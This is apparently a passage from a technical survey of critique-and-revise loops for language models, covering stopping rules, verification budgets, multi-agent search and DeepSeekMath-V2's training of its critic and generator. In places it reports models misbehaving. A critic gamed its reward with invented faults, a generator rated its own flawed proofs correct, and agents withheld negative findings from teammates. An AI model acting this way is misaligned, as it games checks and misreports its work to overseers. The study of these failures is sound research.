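After five checks, nearly all the remaining faulty candidates are ones the critic can't reject. Further checks remove only correct candidates, so the share of accepted answers that are correct begins to fall.

Wu and colleagues' data show how assuming independence can mislead. They estimated a critic's error rates from the pattern of its repeated votes, without knowing which answers were correct. This method gave a false acceptance rate of 23%, but the rate measured against the true labels was 49%. The estimate was probably too low because the critic accepted some faulty answers in most of its votes on them, so the method counted them as correct.

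### Aletheia's three routes

Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, combines acceptance, revision, restarts and abstention in one loop. It has a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, each of which makes several calls to a Gemini model. The Generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language, and the Verifier examines it. As a flowchart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* by Luong and Mirrokni (2026) shows, the verdict then determines one of three routes:

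- If the solution is correct, Aletheia returns it.
- If it needs minor fixes, the Reviser changes it and the new version goes back to the Verifier.
- If it has a critical flaw, the Generator starts again.

The loop continues until the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If the attempts run out, Aletheia reports that it has found no solution.

The Verifier checks the finished solution without the reasoning that produced it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this separation, together with suitable prompts, lets the model recognize flaws it overlooked while writing. The paper offers two possible explanations but does not determine which is right. Training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it has no solution, or a long reasoning trace may act as misleading support for its conclusion,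 making a wrong solution seem more probable than it would on a fresh reading.

Aletheia can also search the web. Training the model to use search greatly reduced citations of nonexistent papers, but subtler errors remained. One solution relied on a "classical result" from a real 1976 paper that does not contain it.

On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. It abstained on one problem and scored 96% on the other 29. Abstention had a much larger effect on FutureMath Basic, an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, where Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems and more than 82% of its answers were correct.

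Aletheia scored roughly 46% overall on FutureMath, according to a chart published by Luong and Mirrokni. Per 100 problems, that means about 46 correct solutions, 10 wrong ones and 44 admissions of failure. A system that solved the same 46 but answered everything would produce 54 wrong solutions. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving ability for higher accuracy, because checking a wrong proof takes an expert's time. Aletheia didn't have to make that trade on this test, since Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel on the same base model, scored only about 38%.

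### Aletheia on research problems

First Proof is a set of ten questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but not yet published. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on them twice in February 2026, using a different base model each time. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. The table gives the majority verdict of the experts who assessed the solutions.

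| Problem | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Feng and colleagues' main result is that Aletheia solved six problems, counting the better of its two runs on each problem. Each run alone solved four or five of the six. A user who received two different proofs of Problem 7 would need an expert, or a better critic, to choose between them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the fatal error in the first of those proofs as highly concealed, and says GPT-5.4 would have difficulty constructing an exact disproof.

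The organizers of First Proof did not assign these grades. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first batch as an informal experiment in which they set no rules and graded no solutions.

Aletheia's record on open problems was much worse. In December 2025, with an earlier base model, it attempted 700 problems that an online database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. It returned 212 solutions, of which mathematicians could grade 200:

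- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one.
- 13 answered the intended question. In four of these cases Aletheia found a new solution to all or part of the problem, and in the other nine the literature already contained one.

Only 6.5% of Aletheia's graded solutions on the Erdős set were useful, compared with more than 82% on FutureMath. The weaker base model explains some of the difference, but most of it arises because Aletheia could rarely solve an open problem. When it did not solve a problem, it returned a faulty or unintended solution about 27% of the time on the Erdős set and about 19% on FutureMath. Even at the FutureMath rate, its 13 useful Erdős solutions would have come with about 130 bad ones.

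Google DeepMind also gave the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved to an older version of Deep Think on the same base model. The older version solved eight of them with about twice the compute. This comparison favors Aletheia because it leaves out the problems that Aletheia failed to solve.

### When to return no answer

Whether to return a doubtful answer depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 4. An answer that is correct with probability b has an expected score of b − 4(1 − b), which is positive only if b is above 80%. If a wrong answer loses c points, the threshold is c/(1 + c).

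A system can apply the same reasoning before it finishes an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies a rule under which the system repeatedly estimates the value of continuing a response and abandons it when that estimate falls below the reward for giving no answer. In a loop, the decision module could make this comparison after every round.

The loop's estimate of the chance that another attempt will succeed should fall as failures accumulate. Suppose the generator has a 20% chance per round of solving half of all problems, and can never solve the rest. Before the first round, the next attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the chance that the generator can solve the problem has fallen to about 10%, and the next attempt has about a 2% chance of success. If a round costs more than 2% of what a correct answer is worth, the loop should stop.

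Stopping early can also lose valuable results. Aletheia's solution to Problem 7 of First Proof, the only one in that set that Feng and colleagues consider publication-grade, took about ten times as much compute as anything they had previously observed. A compute limit based on earlier problems could have ended the run before it found a correct proof.

### Fixed limits and signs of convergence

Most loops have a fixed limit on the number of rounds, which guarantees that they end but takes no account of the drafts. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared fixed limits with several other stopping rules. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote, criticized and revised answers to 60 questions that require facts from more than one passage. It produced six drafts per question, and the study applied every rule to those same drafts to find where the loop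 would stop. The same model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | | 0.670 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | no change | 0.670 |
| Stop when the meaning changes little for two rounds | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| Stop on approval, little change or no rise in score | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
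| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Highest-scoring draft, chosen afterward | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

The critic's approval never ended a run early. Monitoring changes in meaning saved 38% of the tokens, but a limit of three rounds saved more at about the same quality. The rule that used the score needed the most compute of the practical options because it called the judge in every round. Returning the first draft needed the least and scored highest among the practical rules, although that lead could be due to chance. The questions have short answers, so revision has little to improve.

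Shrivastava reads the last row as evidence that a much better draft often exists but can't be identified with any available signal. The judge's scores are noisy, though, so part of the best draft's apparent advantage is probably the winner's curse.

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that repeated refinement changes a text a lot at first and then very little, and suggests stopping once the changes have stayed small for several rounds. But a text can settle while it is still wrong, as in the many failed runs where models kept returning the same draft despite being given an exact list of its faults. Other texts never settle. When GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, even when nothing had gone wrong with the previous one.

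Combining two signals can prevent some of these errors. *TASR* (2026), a rule for systems that retrieve more evidence in each round, stops when the model repeats its last answer and the estimated chance that the answer is correct exceeds 25%. In one example, the model first answered "Titus Andronicus" with an estimate of 30%, so the threshold alone would have stopped the loop there. The next passage led the model to the correct answer, "The Tempest". Without the threshold, the rule stopped on a repeated wrong answer in about 3% of cases, and roughly half of those later became correct. *Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), a system that answers questions about tables in images, stops when the critic is at least 4/5 confident that no further changes are needed, or after three rounds.

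### Score thresholds and learned rules

Raising the threshold for acceptance does not always make a loop safer. Wu and colleagues tested this in a deliberately hostile setting, where they altered numbers or conditions in the reviser's copy of each problem but gave the critic the original. The first round of revision spoiled 79% of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers and fixed 32% of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 70.0% without revision, 69.0% when the loop accepted answers with at least five of eight votes, and 56.2% when it required seven. The stricter rule sent more correct answers to a reviser that usually ruined them. A strict threshold is safer if the loop discards rejected answers or abstains.

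A learned stopping rule estimates from data whether another revision will help. *CoRefine* (2026) argues for such rules over a fixed number of revisions because revised code is not always better than the original. Its controller relies on the model's confidence. Wu and colleagues' rule, VRR-Stop, estimates the critic's two error rates and the reviser's chances of fixing a wrong answer and spoiling a correct one. After each set of votes, it updates the probability that the current answer is correct, and it revises only if that probability is below a limit, U. Estimating the reviser's rates requires up to 300 labelled pairs of answers.

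The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. In the last three rows, the reviser worked from an altered copy of the problem.

| Model and setting | No revision | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, altered | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

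Wu and colleagues emphasize that VRR-Stop beat five fixed revisions by 60.6 points in a test with built-in damage, but most of that margin reflects the damage. In the same test, VRR-Stop beat no revision by 2.2 points, which could be chance. In the normal setting, five fixed revisions did best.

The Llama result shows how a learned rule can fail. That critic passed 39% of correct answers and 36% of faulty ones, so its votes carried almost no information about correctness. The learned rule estimated the critic's false rejection rate at 8%, when the true rate was 61%. It therefore treated each rejection as strong evidence of a fault and kept revising correct answers. VRR-Guard avoided this because it doesn't depend on the estimates.

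All the models in this comparison are small, and a critic and reviser from late 2026 would have different error rates, but choosing a rule would require the same measurements. A developer can take a sample of labeled answers and count how often the critic errs and how often revision fixes or spoils an answer. If the critic barely separates correct answers from faulty ones, a learned rule based on its votes is unsafe. If revision rarely spoils an answer, a fixed limit may be enough.

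### The 4/δ bound

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for how long a loop between a language model and a program verifier will run. The formula assumes four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (statements that remain true each time a loop in the code repeats) and proving the code correct with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the system repeats a stage until it succeeds. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, which is 8 attempts for δ = 0.5 and 40 for δ = 0.1. As long as δ is above zero, the process eventually finishes with probability 1.

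The average of 4/δ follows from the assumptions. Dantas and colleagues checked it with 90,000 simulated trials, and the results agreed closely. The simulation drew its waiting times from the same probability model and used no language model or verifier, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether real loops behave this way. They list tests with real models as future work.

Evidence from real loops contradicts several of the assumptions:

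- **The same δ for every problem.** If δ is 0.5 for half the problems and 0.1 for the rest, the average δ of 0.3 gives a prediction of 13.3 attempts. The true average is 24. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average is infinite.
- **No memory.** The model assumes that a tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In the exact-feedback experiment by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, runs that had begun to repeat old drafts rarely recovered.
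- **No steps backward.** In practice, a failed proof can reveal a bug in the code, and the repaired code then has to compile again.

The guarantee that the loop will finish also doesn't help much in deciding when to give up, because a developer can't tell from a series of failures whether δ is small or zero.

The paper's bound on unusually long runs is wrong even if all the assumptions hold. The bound puts the chance of needing more than k attempts at no more than a constant times (1 − δ)^k, and the paper's constant is at most 8 when δ = 0.5. An engineer who wanted fewer than one run in 1,000 to time out would therefore allow 13 attempts, since 8/2^13 is just under 0.001. But a run is unfinished after 13 attempts if three or fewer of them have succeeded. The probability of that is 378/8,192, or 4.6%, so the timeout would cut off about one run in 22.

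## How loops alternate between expansion and verification

The decision rules in the previous section mostly follow one candidate at a time. Many loops instead keep a pool of candidates, and the decision module has to divide a limited number of model calls between adding candidates and checking existing ones. Too little checking lets wrong candidates multiply and use up further work, but the pool may not contain a correct answer if the loop adds too few candidates.

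Expansion and verification can also require very different amounts of work. Testing code usually takes little work, but checking a proof thoroughly can take more than writing it. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) therefore counts the work of generating a candidate and scoring it with a lightweight reward model separately from the work of each call to the real verifier.

### Counting the wrong candidates

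Suppose the pool contains A wrong candidates. In each round the critic removes m of them, and the generator develops each survivor into b new candidates that inherit its error. The next round starts with b(A − m) wrong candidates. The table shows the results for A = 8 and b = 2.

| Removed per round | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
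| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

To keep the number steady, the critic has to remove a share of 1 − 1/b in each round, which is half for b = 2 and three-quarters for b = 4. This balance is unstable because any distance from the steady number grows by a factor of b per round. If the pool is growing, delay therefore increases the number of candidates the critic has to remove. Removing four per round would have held the pool at 8, but once it has grown to 26, the critic has to remove 13 per round to stop the growth.

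Checking can also save generation calls. Suppose a round starts with eight candidates, each survivor produces two new ones, and every check finds a fault. Removing five candidates takes five checks and leaves three survivors, which produce six new candidates, for a total of 11 calls. Removing only one takes one check and leads to 14 new candidates, for a total of 15 calls. Within a round, the saving disappears once a check takes more compute than generating the b new candidates that a survivor would produce. Real critics also need more checks to remove the same number of faulty candidates, because they miss some faults and spend some checks on correct candidates.

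The count covers only wrong candidates. If the critic also rejects the correct one, the loop can empty the pool without solving the problem.

### When agents share what they have ruled out

Zheng and colleagues, whose two-phase model appeared in the first section, extend this count to agents that share test results. A task is a set of questions, each with several possible answers. A literal is one assertion, such as "the answer to question 1 is 3", and a candidate is a set of literals. Adding a literal to a candidate creates a new branch, and the search ends when an agent finds and verifies the one correct set. Each of the N agents can test m candidates per round and receives results from d other agents, where d is the communication degree.

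Let A_t be the total number of wrong candidates in round t, and let q_t be the chance that one result from a neighbor eliminates a given wrong candidate. Then

A_(t+1) ≈ b(1 − m·q_t)^d · (A_t − mN).

The agents' own tests remove mN candidates. Of the remaining candidates, a share of (1 − m·q_t)^d survives the neighbors' results. Without communication, d is zero, so this share is 1 and the equation reduces to the simple count.

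In physics, an absorbing state is one that a system cannot leave once it has entered it. Here it is the solved search, in which the wrong candidates have died out and the correct one remains. The critical communication degree, d_c, is the value of d at which the wrong candidates neither grow nor shrink overall during T rounds. If the pool is large compared with mN and each shared result eliminates only a small share of candidates,

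d_c ≈ (T − 1) ln b / (m · (q_1 + … + q_(T−1))).

The more often one agent's result applies to another agent's candidates, the fewer neighbors each agent needs. How often it applies depends on the task's structure.

In hierarchical search, each question depends on the previous answer, as when an engineer traces a fault to a subsystem and then to a component. Refuting a candidate removes only the branch below it. There are b^t branches at depth t, so q_t = b^(−t), and

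d_c ≈ (T − 1)(b − 1) ln b / (m[1 − b^(−(T−1))]).

In a deep search, doubling the depth roughly doubles d_c, because the agents spread over more branches and their results become less relevant to one another.

In factorizable search, literals can combine in any order, so refuting one removes every candidate that contains it. If there are |L| possible literals, a candidate at depth t contains t of them. This makes q_t about t/|L|, and

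d_c ≈ 2|L| ln b / (mT).

Doubling the depth now halves d_c, because longer candidates contain more literals that a neighbor may have refuted. With 16 literals, b = 2, m = 1 and T = 4, each agent needs about 5.5 neighbors.

Some searches have no useful threshold. A wrong password guess rules out only that guess, so more agents speed up the search, but communication between them can only prevent repeated guesses. If each step reveals the next, as in following a chain of pointers, neither more agents nor more communication shortens the search.

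### Rule-based agents and language models

Zheng and colleagues tested the prediction with 40 agents on three factorizable tasks: finding a hidden combination in a toy search problem, finding the combination of inputs that triggers a fault in aircraft collision-avoidance software, and identifying which four of 16 possible force terms govern a physical system.

Agents that followed fixed rules matched the theory closely, though on the physics task the measured d_c averaged 17% above the prediction. These agents tested, shared and pruned almost exactly as the equations assume, so the match mainly shows that the approximations are good enough.

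Four language models matched the theory less well. The table gives the measured d_c when the system automatically shared every test result and when the agents chose what to share, though they were still told to help the team. The predictions come from the study and are slightly higher than those from the short formula.

| Agents | Toy, automatic | Toy, free | Aircraft, automatic | Aircraft, free | Physics, automatic | Physics, free |
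|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 6.1 | | 10.9 | | 6.1 | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

The models could choose which candidates to test, which might have let them do better than the random testing in the theory, but none clearly did. They tended to build on literals they had already confirmed and left older, wrong ones untested, and different agents often ran overlapping tests.

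Free communication made matters worse because agents left out results. When agents chose what to share, Qwen3.5-9B disclosed only 36% of its negative findings, compared with 84% for GPT-6 Luna. Negative findings let other agents discard wrong candidates. False reports were rare, at about 1% or less.

More reasoning effort usually raised GPT-6 Luna's d_c. The agents concentrated on the most informative tests, and on the aircraft task the average number of different literals they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3. Yet the share of agents that completed the search stayed the same or rose. A higher d_c therefore means the group prunes less efficiently, but individual agents may still be better at solving the problem.

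Under strong pruning, an agent that starts with only a few candidates can have them all ruled out by evidence from its neighbors, even though large parts of the search remain unexplored. It then has nothing to test or develop and gives the other agents less evidence. Zheng and colleagues call this frontier extinction and suggest it as one possible reason why real groups need more communication than the theory predicts. A loop can avoid it by generating new candidates when the pool runs low.

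### Choosing between a new answer and an old one

In this theory, every round checks candidates and then expands the survivors at a fixed rate. A loop can instead decide before each call whether to write a fresh answer or improve an existing one. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for this called Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS). Fresh answers branch from the root of a tree, and each refinement branches from the answer it revises. An outside evaluator, such as a set of tests, scores every answer from 0 to 1.

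Each step works as follows:

1. The search starts at the root, where it can generate a new answer or move to an existing one.
2. It keeps a probability distribution of likely scores for each option. It draws one random value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest value, a method called Thompson sampling.
3. If "generate" wins, the model writes a new answer at that point. Otherwise the search moves to the chosen answer and repeats the draw there. When it reaches an answer that has no refinements yet, the model refines it.
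4. The evaluator scores the new answer, and the search updates the distributions on the path back to the root.

One version, AB-MCTS-A, groups all existing answers at a point under a single "continue" option. It can model each option with a Beta distribution whose parameters are 0.5 plus the sum of the option's scores and 0.5 plus the sum of their shortfalls from 1. If three fresh answers scored 0.5, 0 and 0, and two refinements scored 0.75 each, "generate" has a Beta(1, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.25, and "continue" has a Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67. The search then writes another fresh answer with probability 10%. If the next two refinements both score 0, the mean for "continue" falls to 0.4 and that probability rises to 29%. Low-scoring refinements therefore shift the budget back toward expansion without a preset phase length.

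The other version, AB-MCTS-M, treats each score as the quality of the original answer plus random variation from refinement. It estimates how much original answers differ in quality and uses that spread to predict how good an untried one would be. The prediction is uncertain, so random draws from it vary widely, and the search still tries new answers even when the existing ones look good.

Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling and with a standard tree search that always generates five answers per expansion. On programming competition problems, public tests were used to guide the search and hidden tests were used to check whether the final program was correct. Each method could make up to 128 calls per problem to GPT-4o or 512 to DeepSeek-V3. At the largest budgets, every version of AB-MCTS beat both alternatives, but with DeepSeek-V3 all the methods performed about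 equally up to around 64 calls.

AB-MCTS-A beat repeated sampling on all three machine learning competitions, while AB-MCTS-M ended slightly behind on one. These experiments used models from 2024, so the adaptive search may need a different number of calls to start doing better with newer models. The method also needs a score that ranks unfinished attempts sensibly. Tests often provide one for code, but few tools do for proofs.

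### Switching phases by rule

A designer can also write the switching rules by hand. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tested a controller with five phases. The controller moves from exploring to executing once there is a plan, and from executing to verifying when at least 75% of the lowest-level goals are done and none is blocked. If the last inspection finds no problem, it moves to consolidating the result. Otherwise it enters a recovery phase, which it leaves when its uncertainty score falls below 0.4 and no critical conflict remains.

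These rules depend on a structured record of goals, assumptions and evidence, which a separate model call extracts after each step of reasoning. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the extraction call found no evidence items on 84% of the problems, so the rules had little input. Inspections occurred in 5% of steps, most runs only moved between exploring and executing, and none reached the final phase. Average accuracy was 15.0%, the same as for a single chain of thought.

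The failure therefore provides little evidence about how phase switching works under good conditions, because the switches hardly ever operated. Stronger models might fill in the record well enough, but Huang did not test that. Accuracy rose to 28.0% in a version that dropped the structured record and used Python programs for competition mathematics and financial questions. The final ReFlect system has no phases either. It sorts each problem by type and sends it to a specialized tool. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 41–56%, compared with 25–35% for a single chain of thought.

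Regular verification phases don't help if the critic finds nothing in them. A preliminary experiment tried the simplest fixed schedule, in which the model filled in a checklist about its own reasoning, within the same text, after every three steps. In an audit of 100 of these checks by Qwen2.5-72B, 90 were stock phrases reporting no problem. The checks changed an answer in only one of 120 runs, from one wrong answer to another.

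### Learning when to switch

Some researchers train the decision module instead of writing its rules. In *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a controller serves as both critic and decision module. It reads the latest draft, writes a critique, and either stops the loop or chooses which of three models should work on the draft next.

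In training, the controller gets half a point for judging the draft correctly and half a point for choosing a model that then solves the problem. It loses 0.25 points for each call to the strongest model and 0.125 for each call to the middle one. Without these penalties, it sent every question to the strongest model.

Fang and colleagues tested two groups of models on seven mathematics benchmarks and limited the strongest model to a quarter of all calls. The controller reached average accuracies of 80.5% and 82.3%, while the best router that chooses a model only once reached 69.1% and 66.5%. The controller called the strongest model less often but was less accurate than that model alone, which scored 85.9%. Most of the gain came from allowing a second turn, and further turns added little. A fixed rule of one critique and one revision might have achieved much of this gain, but the researchers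 did not test one.

ECMR, a controller from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ECMR*, has a wider choice. At each step it can propose an answer, challenge one, verify it, arbitrate between rivals, seek different evidence, correct an agent that has drifted from its role, or stop. It is designed to avoid false consensus, in which agents agree confidently but rely on the same weak reasoning. It estimates this risk as

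g(1 − H)(1 − I),

where g is the share of support for the leading answer, H is the diversity of that support and I is the independence of the evidence, all from 0 to 1. If g = 0.9, H = 0.2 and I = 0.1, the risk is 0.65. With the same level of agreement but H = 0.8 and I = 0.7, it is only 0.05. A trained component adjusts this estimate and blocks stopping when the risk is too high.

ECMR comes closest to directly comparing fixed and adaptive schedules. Every version in the table used GPT-5.4 on the same 9,000 medical, legal and financial questions.

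| Version | Accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 62.1% | 1.0 |
| Same agents and actions, fixed schedule | 80.2% | 4.0 |
| Full adaptive controller | 84.9% | 5.7 |
| Controller with shuffled information about the state | 73.2% | 5.0 |

The fixed schedule accounts for most of the gain over a single call. The adaptive version added 4.7 points but used nearly twice as many tokens, so some of its added gain may come from the extra tokens instead of better timing. Almost all of the 4.7 points came from the hardest third of the questions, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.1%.

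Shuffling the state information lowered the score by 11.7 points even though the number of rounds fell only slightly, so the trained controller relies on that information. The shuffled controller also did worse than the fixed schedule, which shows that adaptive switching can be harmful when its inputs are wrong.

The ECMR figures should be read with caution. The study reports two scores for a fixed schedule with the same roles and actions, 80.2% in one comparison and 74.4% in another. Liu and colleagues calculated the 74.4% and the result for shuffled information by subtracting recorded losses from the main result, which may explain the difference. They also did not release the full set of 9,000 predictions. In a smaller paired test on 150 questions, a version of ECMR scored 76.0% and a single call scored 74.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

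### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its critic and generator

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes alternation on two timescales. During training, the developers improve the critic, then the generator, and repeat. On hard problems, the trained model alternates between writing proofs and checking them.

They began with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. A model wrote candidate proofs, and experts scored a sample of them as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The critic learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the critic's, its reward was

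R_format · R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the report has the required form and 0 otherwise. This reward has a loophole because a critic that gives a flawed proof the right score gets the maximum reward even if the faults it lists don't exist.

A generator cannot repair an invented fault, so Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to check the critic's reports. Experts rated how accurate and well justified a sample of reports was, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The critic's reward then became

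R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating, from 0 to 1. A correct score supported only by invented faults now earns little or nothing. The average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave those ratings itself, so they are weaker evidence than new ratings from experts would be.

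The next step was to train the generator with the critic's score as its reward. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment too:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z).

R_Y is the critic's score for the proof. R_Z, the score for the generator's self-assessment, is the accuracy of the self-assigned score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment's analysis. The table shows the rewards for responses in the required format, assuming that the analysis gets full marks when the generator states the score accurately.

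| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the flaw pays better still.

Training alternates between the critic and the generator because, as the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder for the existing critic to find. Each iteration improves the critic first. The generator then starts from the trained critic and learns to write better proofs, which supply harder examples for the critic's next round of training. From the second iteration on, the critic starts from a model that can both critique and write proofs.

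The new proofs need correct labels, and expert labeling becomes slower as the errors become subtler. Shao and colleagues automated it in three steps:

1. The critic analyzes each proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, it receives a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

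This procedure completely replaced human labeling in the last two iterations. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment but do not give an agreement rate. If the critic misses a type of error in every analysis, the proof is labeled 1 and the next critic learns to accept that error.

### How it searches for a proof

For the hardest problems, the final model acts as both generator and critic. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks before the first revision. In each iteration, the system then takes these steps:

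1. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
2. It pairs each one with eight of its analyses, giving priority to those that report faults.
3. The generator writes one revised proof for each pair, or 512 in all, and they join the pool.

The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 iterations. Each selected proof leads to eight new ones, so b is 8 and the system must drop at least seven of every eight candidates to keep the pool from growing. It ranks the candidates to choose which to drop, so the pool stays the same size even if no check is conclusive.

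Checking takes up most of the calls. If each new proof also gets 64 checks, one iteration needs 512 calls to write proofs and 32,768 to check them. The stopping rule also requires a critic that rarely rejects correct proofs. If a correct proof had an independent 99% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own critic. For the problems it solved completely, its proofs passed all 64 checks. For the others, it usually identified real faults in its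 own work.

Shao and colleagues also tested revision without a shared pool. On 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, they ran 32 separate attempts per problem and allowed each up to seven revisions. The average score rose substantially as they allowed more revisions, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored well above average. But the final critic graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that critic. Some of the improvement could therefore come from proofs with errors that the critic misses.

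### When a fixed schedule is enough

The best adaptive policy is always at least as good as the best fixed one, because an adaptive policy can ignore what it observes. Liu and colleagues prove that it is strictly better if, in the same round, some problems would benefit from more work and others would not. These results apply to the best possible policies. A real controller may estimate the state incorrectly, and it needs training data, extra calls or both.

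A fixed schedule is therefore a good choice when the available signals are poor or the problems are similar in difficulty. It also suits small budgets, which leave little time to learn which branch is promising. In Shrivastava's experiment in the previous section, for example, a limit of three rounds matched the adaptive stopping rules in quality and cost less than most of them.

Exact checks also make a simple schedule more attractive. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* presents ADAP, an algorithm that enlarges the candidate pool and verifies the top-ranked candidates in steps based on powers of two. It needs no prior data on each problem's difficulty. On competition mathematics and programming, with exact answers or hidden tests as the verifier, ADAP was competitive with a method that had information about difficulty.

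Adaptive switching helps more when problems differ widely and partial results are informative. The same reasoning applies within a verification phase. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of checks among candidates and among the qualities each one needs. A loop can then stop checking a candidate once its status is clear.

### Does alternating itself help?

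None of these experiments fully isolates the benefit of alternating. To do that, a study would have to use the same models and the same numbers of new candidates, revisions and checks in every group, and change only the order of the steps. One group would do all its expansion before any verification, and the others would alternate on a fixed or adaptive schedule. A strict version of this study is hard to build because a revision normally uses the result of an earlier check.

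The AB-MCTS experiments gave each method the same number of generation calls. AB-MCTS differs from repeated sampling in two ways, because it both alternates and revises earlier answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either change. The experiments did not include a search that only revised one answer, which would have helped separate the two effects. The standard tree search also alternates and revises, so AB-MCTS's lead over it is better evidence for adaptive branching, although the two searches use different rules to select the next answer.

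*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the timing of checks matters. It compared several methods on MATH-500 at equal budgets of 2 to 128 generations per problem. Best-of-n selection scored only complete solutions, while beam search alternated between extending partial solutions and keeping the best ones. Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small and moderate budgets, then leveled off. The paper's own method, which varies how much checking each intermediate step receives, was the most accurate across budgets. The methods also differ in how they score and select solutions, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

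*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) adds another expansion phase to a method that ranks a fixed pool of answers. It uses the critic's detailed judgments to generate new candidates, then selects again. Its recorded runtime was lower than the ranking method's in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but the paper does not present this as a controlled comparison of efficiency.

DeepSeekMath-V2 leaves the same question open on a larger scale. A full search of 16 iterations writes up to 8,256 proofs, including the first 64. The natural control would be 8,256 independent proofs from the same model with 64 checks each, but Shao and colleagues do not report one. Their expert-graded results show that the whole system works, but not how many of the problems it would have solved without revision.

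## Comparison with single-pass generation

Most reports of a successful loop compare it with one call to the same model. The loop makes many calls, so this comparison can't show whether the criticism helped or the model just had more chances. Premise 5 is that the loop produces a larger gain than the same resources would produce if used another way, and the simplest alternative is to generate more independent answers.

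### Rules for a fair comparison

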